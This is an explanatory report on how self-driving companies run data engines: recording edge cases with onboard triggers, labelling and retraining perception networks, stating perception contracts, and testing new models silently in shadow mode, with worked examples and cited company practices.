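# Fleet data engines: retraining driving perception on edge cases found in deployment

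## How a fleet retraining loop works and what a module contract is

A data engine is a repeated cycle for improving a driving model. A company deploys the model to its vehicles, records the situations it handles badly, labels the recordings, retrains the model on them and sends the new version back to the fleet. The model is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numerical weights. Training adjusts those weights until the program's outputs match labelled examples. Engineers do not write its rules by hand, and they cannot tell from the weights where it will fail. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) contrasts this with traditional sensors, whose working limits engineers know far better.

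Cars keep encountering situations that the training examples did not cover, such as a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights or a van stopped in the lane in front of a low sun. These are called edge cases, meaning rare situations that the current model either handles badly or has seldom trained on. The main attraction of the data engine is that a fleet of many thousands of cars encounters more edge cases in a week than a test team could stage in a year. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, still considers it impossible to find every edge case on the road, and uses simulation to look for some of the rarest before its cars encounter them.

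### Perception, prediction and planning

The classic design for driving software has three modules, according to AI Engineer's page on a 2025 Waymo talk. Perception works out what is around the car, prediction forecasts what those things will do, and planning chooses the turns, acceleration and steering.

Perception turns camera images and, on many cars, radar and laser-scanner returns into a description of the scene that gives the position and speed of each object, such as a van or a cyclist. Prediction uses the recent paths of the car and the road users around it, a map and the state of the traffic lights to produce several likely future paths. Li, Shao and colleagues (2024) report in *Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving* that the task is to predict the next six seconds from two seconds of history in nuScenes and from five seconds in Argoverse 2, two public datasets that researchers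 use for prediction. Planning combines the paths of the surrounding vehicles with the car's own motion to produce the path the car should follow.

Planning relies on perception and prediction for its information about the road. If perception misses a stopped van, prediction doesn't include it in its forecast, and planning computes a path through the space the van occupies. The car will then hit the van even if the planning code has no bugs.

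Not every company keeps this division. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift towards "end-to-end" systems, which engineers train as a single unit so that less information is lost between stages. Some of these systems keep recognisable perception and prediction stages, while others plan without complete perception outputs. Waymo argues that its competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, though it is not a neutral judge (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). The choice matters here because engineers can check a perception module against the truth only if it has an output. Without one, any guarantee has to apply to the behaviour of the whole car.

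### One turn of the loop

In an example round of the loop, a car running the current model drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a van stopped in its lane, with a low sun behind the van. The perception system doesn't detect the van until it is 45 m away. The driver, who noticed it earlier, brakes hard.

The hard braking activates a trigger on the car, which is a rule or small classifier that selects moments worth keeping. The car then saves a clip and uploads it. In Tesla's version, the clip holds one minute of data from all the major sensors, according to Li and colleagues. A network learns very little from one clip, so engineers then search the archive and the rest of the fleet for similar scenes.

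The next step is to label the van's actual position in every frame. Human annotators do part of this work, and offline auto-labelling software does much of the rest. The software can use more computation than the car has, as well as later frames in which the van is close and clearly visible. Engineers add the labelled clips to the training set and retrain the network on old and new examples together.

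The retrained model must then pass the release gate, a set of tests, before the company sends it to the fleet. Some companies also run it in shadow mode, where it processes live sensor data on cars in use and logs its outputs but does not control the car. If the company is satisfied with the results, it sends the update over the air, and the next round of the loop starts from the new version's errors.

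Retraining is difficult mostly because the weights that changed to handle vans in low sun also help detect everything else, so fixing one error can cause others. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) observe in *ScenicProver*, a paper on a tool for verifying such systems, that even a small change, such as retraining one component, can invalidate all earlier analysis of a system that engineers have tested only as a whole.

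Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, popularized the name "data engine". CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot* (2019) quotes him as saying "you spin this data engine loop over and over". Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21* summarizes the talk he gave two years later at a workshop of CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. According to this summary, Tesla had 221 hand-built triggers running on its fleet. The dataset for the first camera-only release of its Autopilot driver assistance had been through the loop seven times and held one million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects, 1.5 petabytes in all. Tesla's engineers also turned wrong predictions into unit tests, fixed checks that later versions have to pass. These figures do not show how often the resulting network failed in any particular condition.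 *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) reports that Tesla had given no further information on the safety argument that should justify moving from silent testing to actual operation.

The method has since spread beyond Tesla. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm treat "data engine" and "data flywheel" as synonyms and list Aurora, Momenta, Rivian and NVIDIA among the companies with a version of it. They put Tesla's intake at over nine billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a somewhat different loop with three parts: a Driver, a Simulator that trains and tests it, and a Critic, a model that evaluates the driving and identifies weak spots. This loop retrains the car's driving behavior as well as its perception.

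### Contracts

Engineers were building systems from parts designed by other firms long before neural networks. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) describes the usual case, in which a main contractor hands subsystems to suppliers under written specifications. A contract is a formal version of such a specification. In the standard notation, which *Pacti* (2023) sets out, it is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about the conditions in which a component will work and G is a guarantee about what it delivers in them. A component implements the contract if it satisfies G whenever its environment satisfies A. Where A fails, the contract requires nothing of the component, so a perception module with a dry-road contract does not break it by missing a van in the snow. Somebody still has to keep the car off snowy roads or supply another contract for them.

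Contracts are useful because they can be combined to reason about the whole system. Vin and colleagues work through the example of an emergency brake with three components. Perception must output the distance to the car ahead within a stated error. The controller must command full braking whenever that distance falls below a speed-dependent danger threshold. The brakes must then reduce the speed by a stated amount. If the three contracts together imply that the car does not hit the one in front, the safety argument does not depend on how the perception network works internally. Engineers can replace the network and check the new one against the same contract without changing the other two components.

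Here is a contract for the van:

> On dry roads at up to 20 m/s, perception reports a stopped vehicle within 80 m, with a position error of at most 0.5 m, in at least 99.9% of encounters.

The dry road and the speed limit form the assumption, and the rest is the guarantee. An encounter means one approach to one stopped vehicle. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any manufacturer. Suppose the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². It travels 20 m before braking and about 33 m while braking, 53 m in total, so a report at 80 m gives planning 27 m to spare. With a report at 45 m, as in the failure above, the car would still be moving at 10 m/s when it reached the van.

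*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) includes requirements of this kind in a complete safety case for a research system that brakes for pedestrians. The system's perception component must identify pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy and locate them to within 50 cm. The operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to drive, is narrow: rural single-lane roads, clear daytime weather, at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian. The developers tested the system only in simulation. The 93% requirement is also much weaker than it looks beside 99.9% of encounters, because a camera takes many images during one approach and the system can miss a pedestrian in one of them without harm. A separate requirement is that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the component misses a pedestrian in at most one image.

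### Two readings of the guarantee

"At least 99.9% of encounters" can mean an average over all conditions or a minimum for each one. Each encounter that the assumption allows falls into one condition, such as clear midday, night, or low sun ahead. If p(s) is the share of these encounters in condition s, and q(s) is the probability that perception delivers what it should in that condition, then the average reading requires the sum of p(s) × q(s) over all conditions to be at least 0.999. The every-condition reading requires q(s) to be at least 0.999 in each condition.

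The shares p(s) make up the operating distribution, which is how often each situation occurs for the deployed vehicles. A network that satisfies the every-condition reading also satisfies the average reading, whatever the shares are, but a network can satisfy the average reading without satisfying the every-condition reading. Suppose low sun accounts for one encounter in a thousand, and perception fails in half of those but in only 0.03% of all the others. The average success rate is 99.92%, so the contract holds on the average reading despite the failures in low sun. If low sun rises to five encounters in a thousand, perhaps because the fleet has started serving an east–west commuter road, the average drops to 99.72% and the contract fails, even though the network's weights haven't changed.

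Measurements on real images show the same masking. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) compares the two kinds of guarantee, which it calls "marginal" and "conditional", on an object detector trained on BDD100K, a public collection of driving images. The detector found 65.3% of the people in the whole validation set, 65.0% in clear daytime images and about 58% on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate was 25%, based on only 22 people, of whom the detector found five. The true rate in fog could be much higher because the sample is so small, but someone who saw only the overall figure, which covers more than 24,000 people, would have no reason to investigate.

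Safety engineers tend to want a contract to hold under every condition. Under one of the SMIRK requirements, for example, the component must perform as required in all situations the car may encounter within its design domain. The "perception contract" that Miao and colleagues use is stricter and contains no percentage. It requires the output of perception to lie within a tolerated set for every state of the car within a safe set and every environment within a stated range. Any output from that tolerated set must leave the controller able to keep the car safe.

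The every-condition reading is hard to demonstrate. Supporting a 99.9% claim with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure, and this reading requires that many in each condition. It also requires an agreed list of conditions. Dividing conditions too finely can leave only one encounter in each. Herd and colleagues had roughly this problem with trucks on foggy nights, because their test set held only one, which the detector missed. The list must also be complete, because a condition left off it gets averaged into another.

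The operating distribution also depends partly on how the car drives. Miao and colleagues write the closed loop as x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(x(t), e))). Perception h produces an estimate from the present state x and the environment e, and the controller g uses that estimate to choose an action. The physics f then determines the next state from the present state and the action, and the cameras record that next state. An update that makes the car follow at a longer distance therefore changes the ranges and angles at which the car sees stopped vehicles. Other drivers also adjust to the new behaviour, and Waymo points out that a replayed recording cannot show this. A change in the operating distribution caused by the system's own update is called closed-loop shift.

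In the van example, the company has collected several thousand clips of stopped vehicles in low sun and retrained the network on them, and the new network scores better on recent recordings. It very likely detects such vans earlier. But before planning can rely on the contract's figures of 80 m and 0.5 m again, perception must also have kept its old performance in the conditions nobody was working on, and the encounters in the test must resemble those the updated cars will have. A single round of retraining may therefore fit the latest data without restoring the contract. Whether many successive rounds would solve this is a separate problem.

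## How vehicles decide which moments to record

Cars record far more than a company can upload, store or label. The figures in Dynamically Typed for Tesla's 1.5-petabyte training set of 2021 work out at 1.5 gigabytes per ten-second video. At that rate, an hour of driving fills 540 gigabytes, and a million cars each driving an hour a day would produce 540 petabytes daily, 360 times the whole training set. The estimate is rough because the 1.5 petabytes may include labels and other files, but even a tenth of that daily volume would be unmanageable. Amazon Web Services' *How Rivian transformed its Autonomy data ingestion* reports that Rivian, an American maker of electric pickups and SUVs, has to upload, store and process terabytes of data a day from its test fleet alone.

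A network would also learn very little from most of this material. Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance systems, points out in *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) that ordinary driving consists mainly of lane following, traffic lights and predictable traffic. Collecting more of it brings diminishing returns on rare cases.

The car usually holds only the latest stretch of sensor data in memory and keeps overwriting it. When a trigger fires, the car saves the data from shortly before and after that moment. Rivian's cars then tag, compress and upload the clip, according to Coconote's *Rivian Autonomy & AI Roadmap*, a machine transcript of a December 2025 company presentation.

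A trigger can only detect signs that tend to accompany perception mistakes, because the car has no record of what was really on the road to compare its perception against.

### Signs of a mistake

The driver's behavior is the most obvious sign that a moment is worth recording. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Chen and Yang, 2023) proposes a module that reads speed and turning rate from the car's internal data network and looks for zigzagging, hard braking or acceleration, large steering angles and any activation of the automatic emergency brake. If the car has a professional safety operator, they can also start a recording by hand. *Technically Speaking* (2022), from the robotaxi developer Motional, lists brake taps, swerves and safety-driver takeovers among the events the company uses to choose test scenarios.

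This sign is valuable because a human driver doesn't share the network's weaknesses. But it is noisy, since people brake hard for many reasons and take over just because their exit is coming up. It is also more likely to catch the network's mistakes when drivers react late. In the example of the van in low sun, a driver who notices the van from 150 m away can stop over 130 m with a deceleration of only about 1.5 m/s². A hard-braking trigger would miss that stop, even though the network made the same mistake.

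Rivian has a trigger that could catch the gentle stop. It fires when the path the human drove diverges from the path the model predicted. If the model hasn't detected the van, it predicts that the car will continue at 20 m/s, so any slowing by the driver counts as a difference. Drivers also differ from the model by preference, such as keeping further left or taking a bend more slowly, so the engineers have to set the tolerance wide enough to exclude most of these differences.

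Disagreement inside the system is another sign that a moment may be worth recording. If two cameras with overlapping views, or a camera and a radar, report different objects in the area they share, at least one report is wrong. Huang and colleagues also include contradictions between modules, such as when a car detects an obstacle ahead but doesn't try to avoid it. They classify these checks as "shadow mode", using the term more loosely than is common. It usually means that a second model runs silently and the car logs where its outputs differ from those of the model in control.

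A vehicle can check for flickering detections with only one camera. If the network detects a van in ten consecutive frames, loses it for three and then detects it again, either the three empty frames or the other detections are wrong, because a van can't disappear for a tenth of a second. The check takes almost no compute and works without a driver, but the network must detect the object at least some of the time.

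Most detectors also attach a confidence score to each output, and a trigger can save the frames with intermediate scores. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend three signals for noticing, without labels, that the road no longer resembles the training data: changes in confidence, the statistical distance between the network's internal features on live images and on reference images, and the output of a detector built to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

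Huang and colleagues describe a detector of that last kind. They train a "one-class" classifier only on normal driving, so it learns the region where normal examples fall and flags anything outside it. They use separate classifiers for perception features, predicted paths and planned paths. The version on the car has to be light, but a deep network on the server can repeat the check more thoroughly on uploaded clips. Their design also labels each clip with the check that captured it, which is useful later because clips from hard braking and clips from flickering detections leave out different things.

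Each of these triggers responds to general signs of trouble. When engineers already know that the network performs poorly on a particular kind of object, such as tyres lying in the road, they need a trigger that detects that object.

### A classifier for a named object

Tesla has a patent on such a trigger, with Karpathy as the inventor. It applied for the European version in 2019, and the European Patent Office granted it on 28 May 2025. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025) addresses a circular problem. A company needs thousands of pictures of tyres to train a network to recognise them, but it needs something that already recognises tyres to find those pictures. Karpathy's solution is to collect the training pictures with a poor recogniser and use them to train a good one.

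The engineers begin with perhaps 100 to 1,000 images of tyres on roads, along with images without tyres. These are far too few to train a driving network from scratch, so the engineers run them through a copy of the network already in the cars. This network processes an image in a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. In the later layers, the list describes the content of the scene more than its individual pixels. The engineers read out the list from one of the intermediate layers, often the second to last.

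The final layer would be a worse choice because it keeps only what the network needs for its current task. In one of Karpathy's examples, the final output has 32 numbers and the layer before it has 64, which carry more information about the scene. Engineers can train classifiers on several layers and weigh each one's accuracy against the computation it requires.

They then train a small classifier to separate tyre images from the others using only this list. It can be a small neural network or a support vector machine, a simple method that draws a boundary between two groups of examples. In its simplest form the classifier is a list of weights w and an offset b, and the score for an image whose layer output is z is

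> score = w · z + b

If the layer has 1,024 numbers, the classifier has 1,024 weights and one offset. A few hundred examples can be enough to train a classifier this small, because the driving network has already learned to describe road scenes and the classifier has to learn only which parts of the description go with tyres. Running the trigger also adds little computation, since the car already computes z to drive.

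In the patent's examples, the classifier gives each image a score from −1 to 1, and an image that scores 0.7 qualifies for upload if the threshold is 0.5. The car can also apply the classifier separately to each part of an image, which helps with small things such as animals and shopping trolleys.

Engineers can require other conditions in addition to a high score. The patent's examples include the time of day, the type of road, the weather, the steering angle, and whether the driver has just switched off an automated feature. A trigger for tunnels might record only at dawn and dusk. To avoid collecting the same scene repeatedly, it might upload at most once every 30 minutes, and only after the car has been driving for at least 20 minutes.

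The classifier and its conditions fit in a small file, which the company can send over the air without updating the driving software. Karpathy gives the example of a cobblestone trigger that starts gathering images within minutes of being sent. A car might store 50 to 100 classifiers and run 20 to 40 at a time, switching to the one for tunnel exits when the map shows a tunnel nearby. The classifiers can also run while a human is driving, because the network processes images then too.

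The server can also direct the search. If several cars report the same object in one place, it can instruct others nearby to run the same classifier, or to upload images regardless of the classifier's score. The uploads help because a classifier trained on so few examples may fail to recognise the tyre from another angle. Those missed views are useful for training because the classifier got them wrong.

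People or a more accurate offline model then check the uploads and discard the mistaken ones. The rest go into the next round of labelling and retraining.

Once the retrained network reaches the cars, the old triggers can no longer be used, because each weight in w applies to a particular position in the layer's output and retraining changes what those positions represent. If the 17th number used to rise for round, dark objects, it may now respond to lane markings. Karpathy therefore has the trigger run alongside a network that matches the one it was trained on, and describes the company letting the old triggers expire and sending out new ones trained on the new network.

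Replacing the triggers is probably quick, because the engineers still have the labelled images and can run them through the new network. But it makes reports harder to compare over time. If reports of tyres fall by half after an update, the roads may have fewer tyres or the new trigger may be less sensitive to them. In the patent's design, each upload can carry identifiers for the network, the trigger and the software version, so engineers can at least tell which versions produced it.

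The patent describes a design that Tesla's cars may not use. Tesla did run searches for named objects early on. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, one such search brought in tens of thousands of new stop sign images, which the company used to improve its model. By 2021 it had the 221 hand-written triggers that Karpathy mentioned in his talk, and it adjusted them in each round of the loop. That count is now five years old, so it is weak evidence of what the fleet runs today.

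### Why most alarms are false

A trigger for a rare object produces mostly false alarms even when it is accurate by ordinary standards. Suppose a tyre appears in one frame per million, and the trigger fires on 90% of the frames with a tyre (its recall) and 0.1% of the frames without one. Over a billion frames, it would correctly flag 900 frames and falsely flag about one million.

| | Tyre in the frame | No tyre | Total |
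|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 900 | 999,999 | 1,000,899 |
| Trigger stays silent | 100 | 998,999,001 | 998,999,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. The trigger fires on just one empty frame in a thousand, but empty frames outnumber frames with a tyre by a million to one. For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to drop to about one in 1.1 million.

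The limit of one upload per half-hour keeps costs down, but it works poorly with such a trigger. At 30 frames a second, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means a false alarm every 33 seconds on average. After each upload the car waits 30 minutes, and then another false alarm soon uses the next slot. The car can upload a hit during less than 2% of the driving time, so only about 16 of the 900 real hits reach the server. This assumes that false alarms are independent from frame to frame. In practice they come in bursts, such as when a round drain cover stays in view for several seconds, so the loss would be smaller. A better rule, also among Karpathy's examples, is to keep only the highest-scoring image from a given place within the last ten minutes.

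Engineers can also raise the threshold, which removes false alarms but lowers recall. This is often worthwhile in a large fleet. A trigger that finds only 10% of the tyres still brings in 100 frames per billion, and a million cars record a billion frames in about 33 seconds of driving each. However, the company loses variety, because the tyres with the highest scores look most like the first few hundred examples.

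Another option is to check the images again on the server. If an offline model has the same error rates as the trigger and makes its errors independently, it reduces the million false alarms to about 1,000 and keeps 810 of the 900 real hits. People can review those 1,810 images in a day or so. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since both models may well mistake a drain cover for a tyre if the two look alike. Images that both models get wrong are still good training examples once they are correctly labelled.

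### Current selection systems

Several companies now do much of the selecting after the drive, using larger models and richer searches than a car can run. In 2022, Motional had offline software that labeled the logs from its cars and computed hundreds of attributes for each moment, such as the car's speed and the type, distance and lane of each nearby vehicle. Engineers could then find examples of a car cutting in by writing a database query. The company needed such tools when it expanded to Santa Monica, where its cars met many more pedestrians carrying surfboards than in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh or Singapore.

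Searching by attribute finds only things that somebody thought to define. Searching by embedding partly removes this limit. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes for an image or a piece of text, and the network is trained to give similar lists to an image and a description that fits it. To find mattresses on a motorway, the system computes the embedding of those words and retrieves the images with the closest embeddings, even if nobody has labelled a mattress. Abbaspour and colleagues combine embedding search with recorded attributes and map data from OpenStreetMap.

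Mobileye has automated the choice of query too. In May 2026 it introduced Meteor, a system of AI agents that searches millions of hours of recorded driving. Meteor starts with a failure, such as a road hazard the car did not detect, and generates a hypothesis about the cause. In Mobileye's example, the hypothesis is that the driving model gives too little weight to small, low or oddly shaped obstacles that blend into the road or appear far away. Meteor turns the hypothesis into searches for similar scenes and checks whether the model also fails on those. If it does, Meteor passes representative clips on for training.

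The checking step improves on collecting lookalikes of a bad clip, because a single failure has many possible causes and the most obvious one may be wrong. Mobileye deliberately excludes "black swan" events, combinations too unusual to realistically train against. That is sensible for a training tool, but it limits the method to errors that recur. Mobileye receives daily uploads from more than eight million vehicles. The company describes what Meteor is designed to do but gives no figures for how often the hypotheses are right.

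Choosing which moments to record is harder for Waymo than for companies whose customers drive, because a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to brake hard or take over. Waymo instead uses an evaluation model called the Critic. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the Critic examining the millions of miles that the fleet drives each week for breaches of safety and traffic law, jerky turns and uncomfortable braking. The company also uses complaints and other feedback from riders and communities.

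Waymo does this work with small models trained to imitate much larger ones, which would be too slow to run over so many miles. Waymo argues that without a good Critic the driving software risks "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains because, as Waymo explained in 2025, the Critic and the driving software both derive from the same underlying model. If that model has never learned to recognise a certain object, both may overlook it. Because the Critic evaluates driving, it is also unlikely to flag a moment when the car overlooked an object but passed it at a safe distance.

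Rivian still relies heavily on triggers in the car. Fortune (2025) reported that its chief executive, RJ Scaringe, described a "carefully designed data policy" for picking out interesting events. According to the presentation that Coconote transcribed, engineers can write a trigger for anything the onboard model detects, including jaywalkers, drivers who run red lights and large animals in the road. They can send it to customers' cars immediately, outside the normal update cycle, much as in Tesla's patent. The clips arrive already tagged, and Rivian organises and labels them automatically in its cloud. It also groups them into clusters such as dusk, tight merges, animals and bicycle racks.

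Cloud search can only find what the cars have uploaded, so for a fleet of customers' cars, the onboard triggers limit what data every later stage can use. A company can probably collect much fuller logs from fleets it owns and services, but these fleets are smaller and encounter fewer rare events.

### Mistakes that set off no trigger

If the van in the example were a few metres to the right, half on the shoulder, the car could pass with a metre to spare. With the sun just as low, the network would still miss the van completely. The driver would see it, judge that there was room and drive on.

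Suppose the network misses a van stopped on the shoulder in sun glare. No trigger is likely to fire. The driver doesn't brake or swerve, and the car follows the path the model predicted. The detection doesn't flicker because the network never detects the van, and it classifies the shoulder as empty with high confidence. If the car has only cameras, and only the one facing the sun can see the van, no other sensor or view can contradict that result. A classifier for stopped vans might help if one had been sent to the fleet, but its input comes from the same network's layers. If glare has erased the van from those layers, no choice of classifier weights can recover it.

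This silent miss matters for the contract, which guarantees that perception reports a stopped vehicle within 80 m in every encounter, including harmless ones. The same miss could cause a collision if the next van stands a metre further left. A company that counts only the failures its triggers caught will underestimate the failure rate. Its count may even fall when a new version makes mistakes more consistently. For example, a network that used to detect the van intermittently and now never detects it has become worse, but it sets off fewer triggers.

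The most direct way to reduce the problem is to add a different kind of sensor. Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, do not depend on sunlight and may detect the van when the camera does not. Rivian plans to fit lidar to its R2 model from late 2026, which would give a large fleet of customers' cars a separate measurement of distance. But a trigger can compare the sensors only if they produce separate outputs, and Rivian's network merges camera, radar and lidar data early into a single description of the scene. This is probably better for driving, but a disagreement trigger would need additional outputs that each rely on one sensor.

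Motional compares the car's detections with those of an offline system, which can use more computation and finds objects that the car missed. Motional collects these objects into a separate dataset and trains on them. This catches misses even when no driver reacts, provided that the log reaches the server and the sensors recorded some trace of the object.

Other cars and people can also flag a location. Under Tesla's patent, once several cars have reported something at one location, the server can collect images there from cars whose own classifiers found nothing. A car approaching with the sun behind it might detect the van and so reveal that a car coming the other way had missed it. Waymo uses feedback from riders and communities in a similar way, though a rider is unlikely to report a van that the taxi passed without incident.

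All of these remedies depend on a human or machine observer that does better than the network. Random sampling needs no such observer at the moment of recording. The car saves short clips at random times, and people or offline software later work out what was there. A silent miss is therefore as likely to enter the sample as any other moment of the same length.

Random sampling is a very inefficient way to collect rare examples. A million random frames would contain one frame with a tyre on average, whereas the trigger above would have found 900 in a billion. Random sampling is useful for discovering and counting failures that nobody thought to look for. If silent misses occur in one out of every 10,000 minutes of driving, a random sample of 30,000 minutes, or 500 hours, has a 95% chance of including at least one. At the data rate of Tesla's 2021 dataset, that sample would take up 270 terabytes,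 less than a fifth of what Tesla stored then. Estimating the rate with any precision would take several times more data, because one or two cases are compatible with a wide range of true rates.

The two ways of collecting clips produce very different samples. In the earlier example, low sun made up only one encounter in 1,000, but if every failure triggers an upload, it accounts for about 63% of the clips. That share is roughly right for training but badly misrepresents how often low sun occurs on the road, so failure rates from these clips need correcting for how the car selected them. A company can also oversample at random, for instance by saving ten times as many minutes in low sun, as long as it records the sampling probability it used.

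According to Coconote's transcript, Rivian's head of autonomy, James Philbin, said that "the vast majority of boring driving data is never captured". Rivian could still be recording a small random sample. That would be useful because if a car fails to detect a van on the shoulder, the data from that moment will be treated as boring.

Even a random sample covers only the driving that a company is allowed to record. Rivian owners can switch off the sharing of exterior camera data, according to EV Sportline's *Rivian Expands Autonomy Data Sharing Controls*, a post by a seller of car accessories. The cars used to block recording for the first and last three minutes of every drive, and a late-2025 update replaced this with zones around saved places such as home and work. There are good privacy reasons for such rules, but they also mean that the sample underrepresents driveways and residential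 streets, and sampling elsewhere cannot show how well the network detects a child behind a parked car there.

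## Running a new model silently in shadow mode

Triggers flag possible mistakes by the model already in use. Shadow mode lets a company find out what mistakes a new model will make on real roads before releasing it, without putting anyone at risk. Both models receive the same sensor data, but the new model's output is only logged while the released model or a person drives.

The log can be small. For each frame, it can list the objects the new model detected, with their positions and speeds, or record the path the model would have chosen. The car can compare this output with a reference as it drives and save the full sensor clip only when the two differ by more than a set tolerance.

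### Choosing a reference

The driver's braking and steering are available on every car as a check on the silent model. If the model detects a van in the lane and the driver carries on at full speed, the van probably wasn't there. The comparison is coarse, though, because it can't show that the model placed a real van three metres too far away.

Comparing the new model with the released one is much finer because the released model also lists every object it detects in every frame. But a disagreement between the models doesn't show which one is right. Suppose the released model misses 5% of stopped vans and the new one misses 4%, including 3% that both miss. The two disagree on 3% of the vans, and the new model is right in two-thirds of those cases. Engineers can't work out that fraction from the disagreements alone, and the log has no record of the vans that both models missed.

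A radar can expose some of these shared misses, although it makes its own errors. Labels that people and offline software make later are usually the best reference. They are also the most expensive, because the car has to upload the clip first.

The fullest public account of a company running a new model in shadow mode is Karpathy's 2021 talk on Tesla's Autopilot. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021), Tesla installed a new network in customers' cars, ran it without letting it issue commands, and compared its output with the older network's output, the radar data and the driver's behaviour. This tested perception, since the network detected objects and estimated their distance, speed and acceleration. The article doesn't mention testing a planner this way.

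Some outside descriptions of Tesla's shadow mode differ from this. Li and colleagues write that after one car records an edge case, Tesla switches on shadow mode in many others to search for similar scenes. That is more like the tyre trigger than a test of a new model. Tesla may do both, but the name alone doesn't show that every car runs a complete copy of the next driving software all the time. Neither TechTalks nor Dynamically Typed reports how many cars ran the silent network, how far they drove or how often the network disagreed with the references.

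### The situations a silent model never meets

Silent testing is useful for a perception module because the network processes real glare, rain and dirt on the lens, and whether it detects a van in a given frame doesn't depend on whether anything acts on the result. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, observe that scoring on recorded images has been very fruitful for systems with separate modules. However, the images the network sees depend on whoever is driving the car.

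In the van example, suppose a human driver notices the van at 150 m, reacts for one second and then brakes gently, at about 1.5 m/s². The new software would behave differently. Its perception reports the van at 80 m, as the contract requires, and its planner reacts for one second and brakes at 6 m/s². The two cars approach the van at these speeds:

| Distance to the van | Human driving | New software driving |
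|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 17.5 m/s | 20 m/s |
| 80 m | 15.7 m/s | 20 m/s |
| 60 m | 13.6 m/s | 20 m/s |
| 40 m | 11.1 m/s | 12.6 m/s |

With this driver, the silent network is never 60 m from the van at 20 m/s, but the new software would be on every approach. The human's approach is also easier for the network. Between 80 m and 60 m, a camera running at 30 frames a second takes about 41 images from the human-driven car and 30 from a car driven by the new software, so the network has more chances to detect the van when the human drives. Hard braking also tips the car's nose down and shifts the camera's view much more than gentle braking does. If the driver changes lanes at 120 m instead, the log will contain no images of the van directly ahead at close range.

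This gap fits the formula for the average reading of the contract, with q(s) now describing the new perception model. Let p_current(s) be the share of encounters that fall into situation s under the current driver, and p_new(s) the share once the new system is driving. Then

> success rate in shadow mode = sum over s of p_current(s) × q(s)
>
> success rate after release = sum over s of p_new(s) × q(s)

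*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, explains that open-loop tests score a model in situations an expert driver gets into, while closed-loop tests score it in situations that result from its own driving. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) formally describes this distinction for systems trained on recordings of a reference driver.

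The difference between the two sums can be large. Suppose human drivers brake early in 98% of encounters and late in 2%, and the network succeeds in 99.98% of the early-braking encounters and 96% of the late-braking ones. Its success rate in shadow mode is 99.90%, which just satisfies the contract. If the new planner then brakes late in 90% of encounters, the success rate falls to 96.4%, even though the network is the same.

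Engineers can reduce this problem for perception by scoring early and late braking separately. To support a 99.9% claim for late braking, they need about 3,000 late-braking encounters without a failure, and therefore about 150,000 encounters in all. A million cars that each met one stopped van a month would supply these in less than five days, though someone would still have to establish where the van was each time. Weighting can't help with situations that human drivers never get into, because the log has no examples of them.

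A silent planner has a worse problem because the car never carries out its choices. The new planner might begin braking firmly from 20 m/s at 80 m, but by then the human driver has already slowed the car to 15.7 m/s, and the planner calls for a milder stop. The human's driving corrects the car's position again before the next frame, so the planner's own errors never build up. If the planner would have braked so hard that a lorry hit the car from behind, the log can't show the collision, because the lorry driver was responding to the human's gentle stop.

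The recording also fixes the car's progress along the road, so it can't show whether a planner would gain safety by driving slowly or speed by taking risks. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark built on highway work zones, found such a difference only when two planners drove in a simulator. One completed 80% of the route on average, while the slower one completed 76% but committed proportionally fewer infractions. Their overall scores, 0.65 and 0.63 from a single run over 85 routes, were too close to rank them.

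### Tesla's removal of radar

Tesla used repeated shadow rounds to prepare Autopilot to estimate the distance and speed of other vehicles with cameras alone, instead of cameras combined with a forward-facing radar. In each round, according to TechTalks, the camera-only network ran silently in customers' cars while triggers picked out inconsistencies and difficult scenes, such as tunnel exits and cars carrying objects on the roof.

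Karpathy reported seven of these rounds. They produced the dataset of one million clips and six billion labelled objects mentioned earlier, with labels that included each object's depth and velocity. The team took four months to develop the triggers. Tesla was about to drop radar, but the engineers used it throughout to check the offline labels and to compare with the silent network on the road.

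Karpathy claimed that the vision system had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was now "starting to contribute noise". Dynamically Typed reports that the camera-only system had higher precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and higher recall than the combined camera and radar system. Neither account gives the figures. Karpathy also showed clips in which a bridge abutment or a parked truck confused the older system but not the new one. A post on the blog of Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, remarked that he was unlikely to show clips in which the older system did better.

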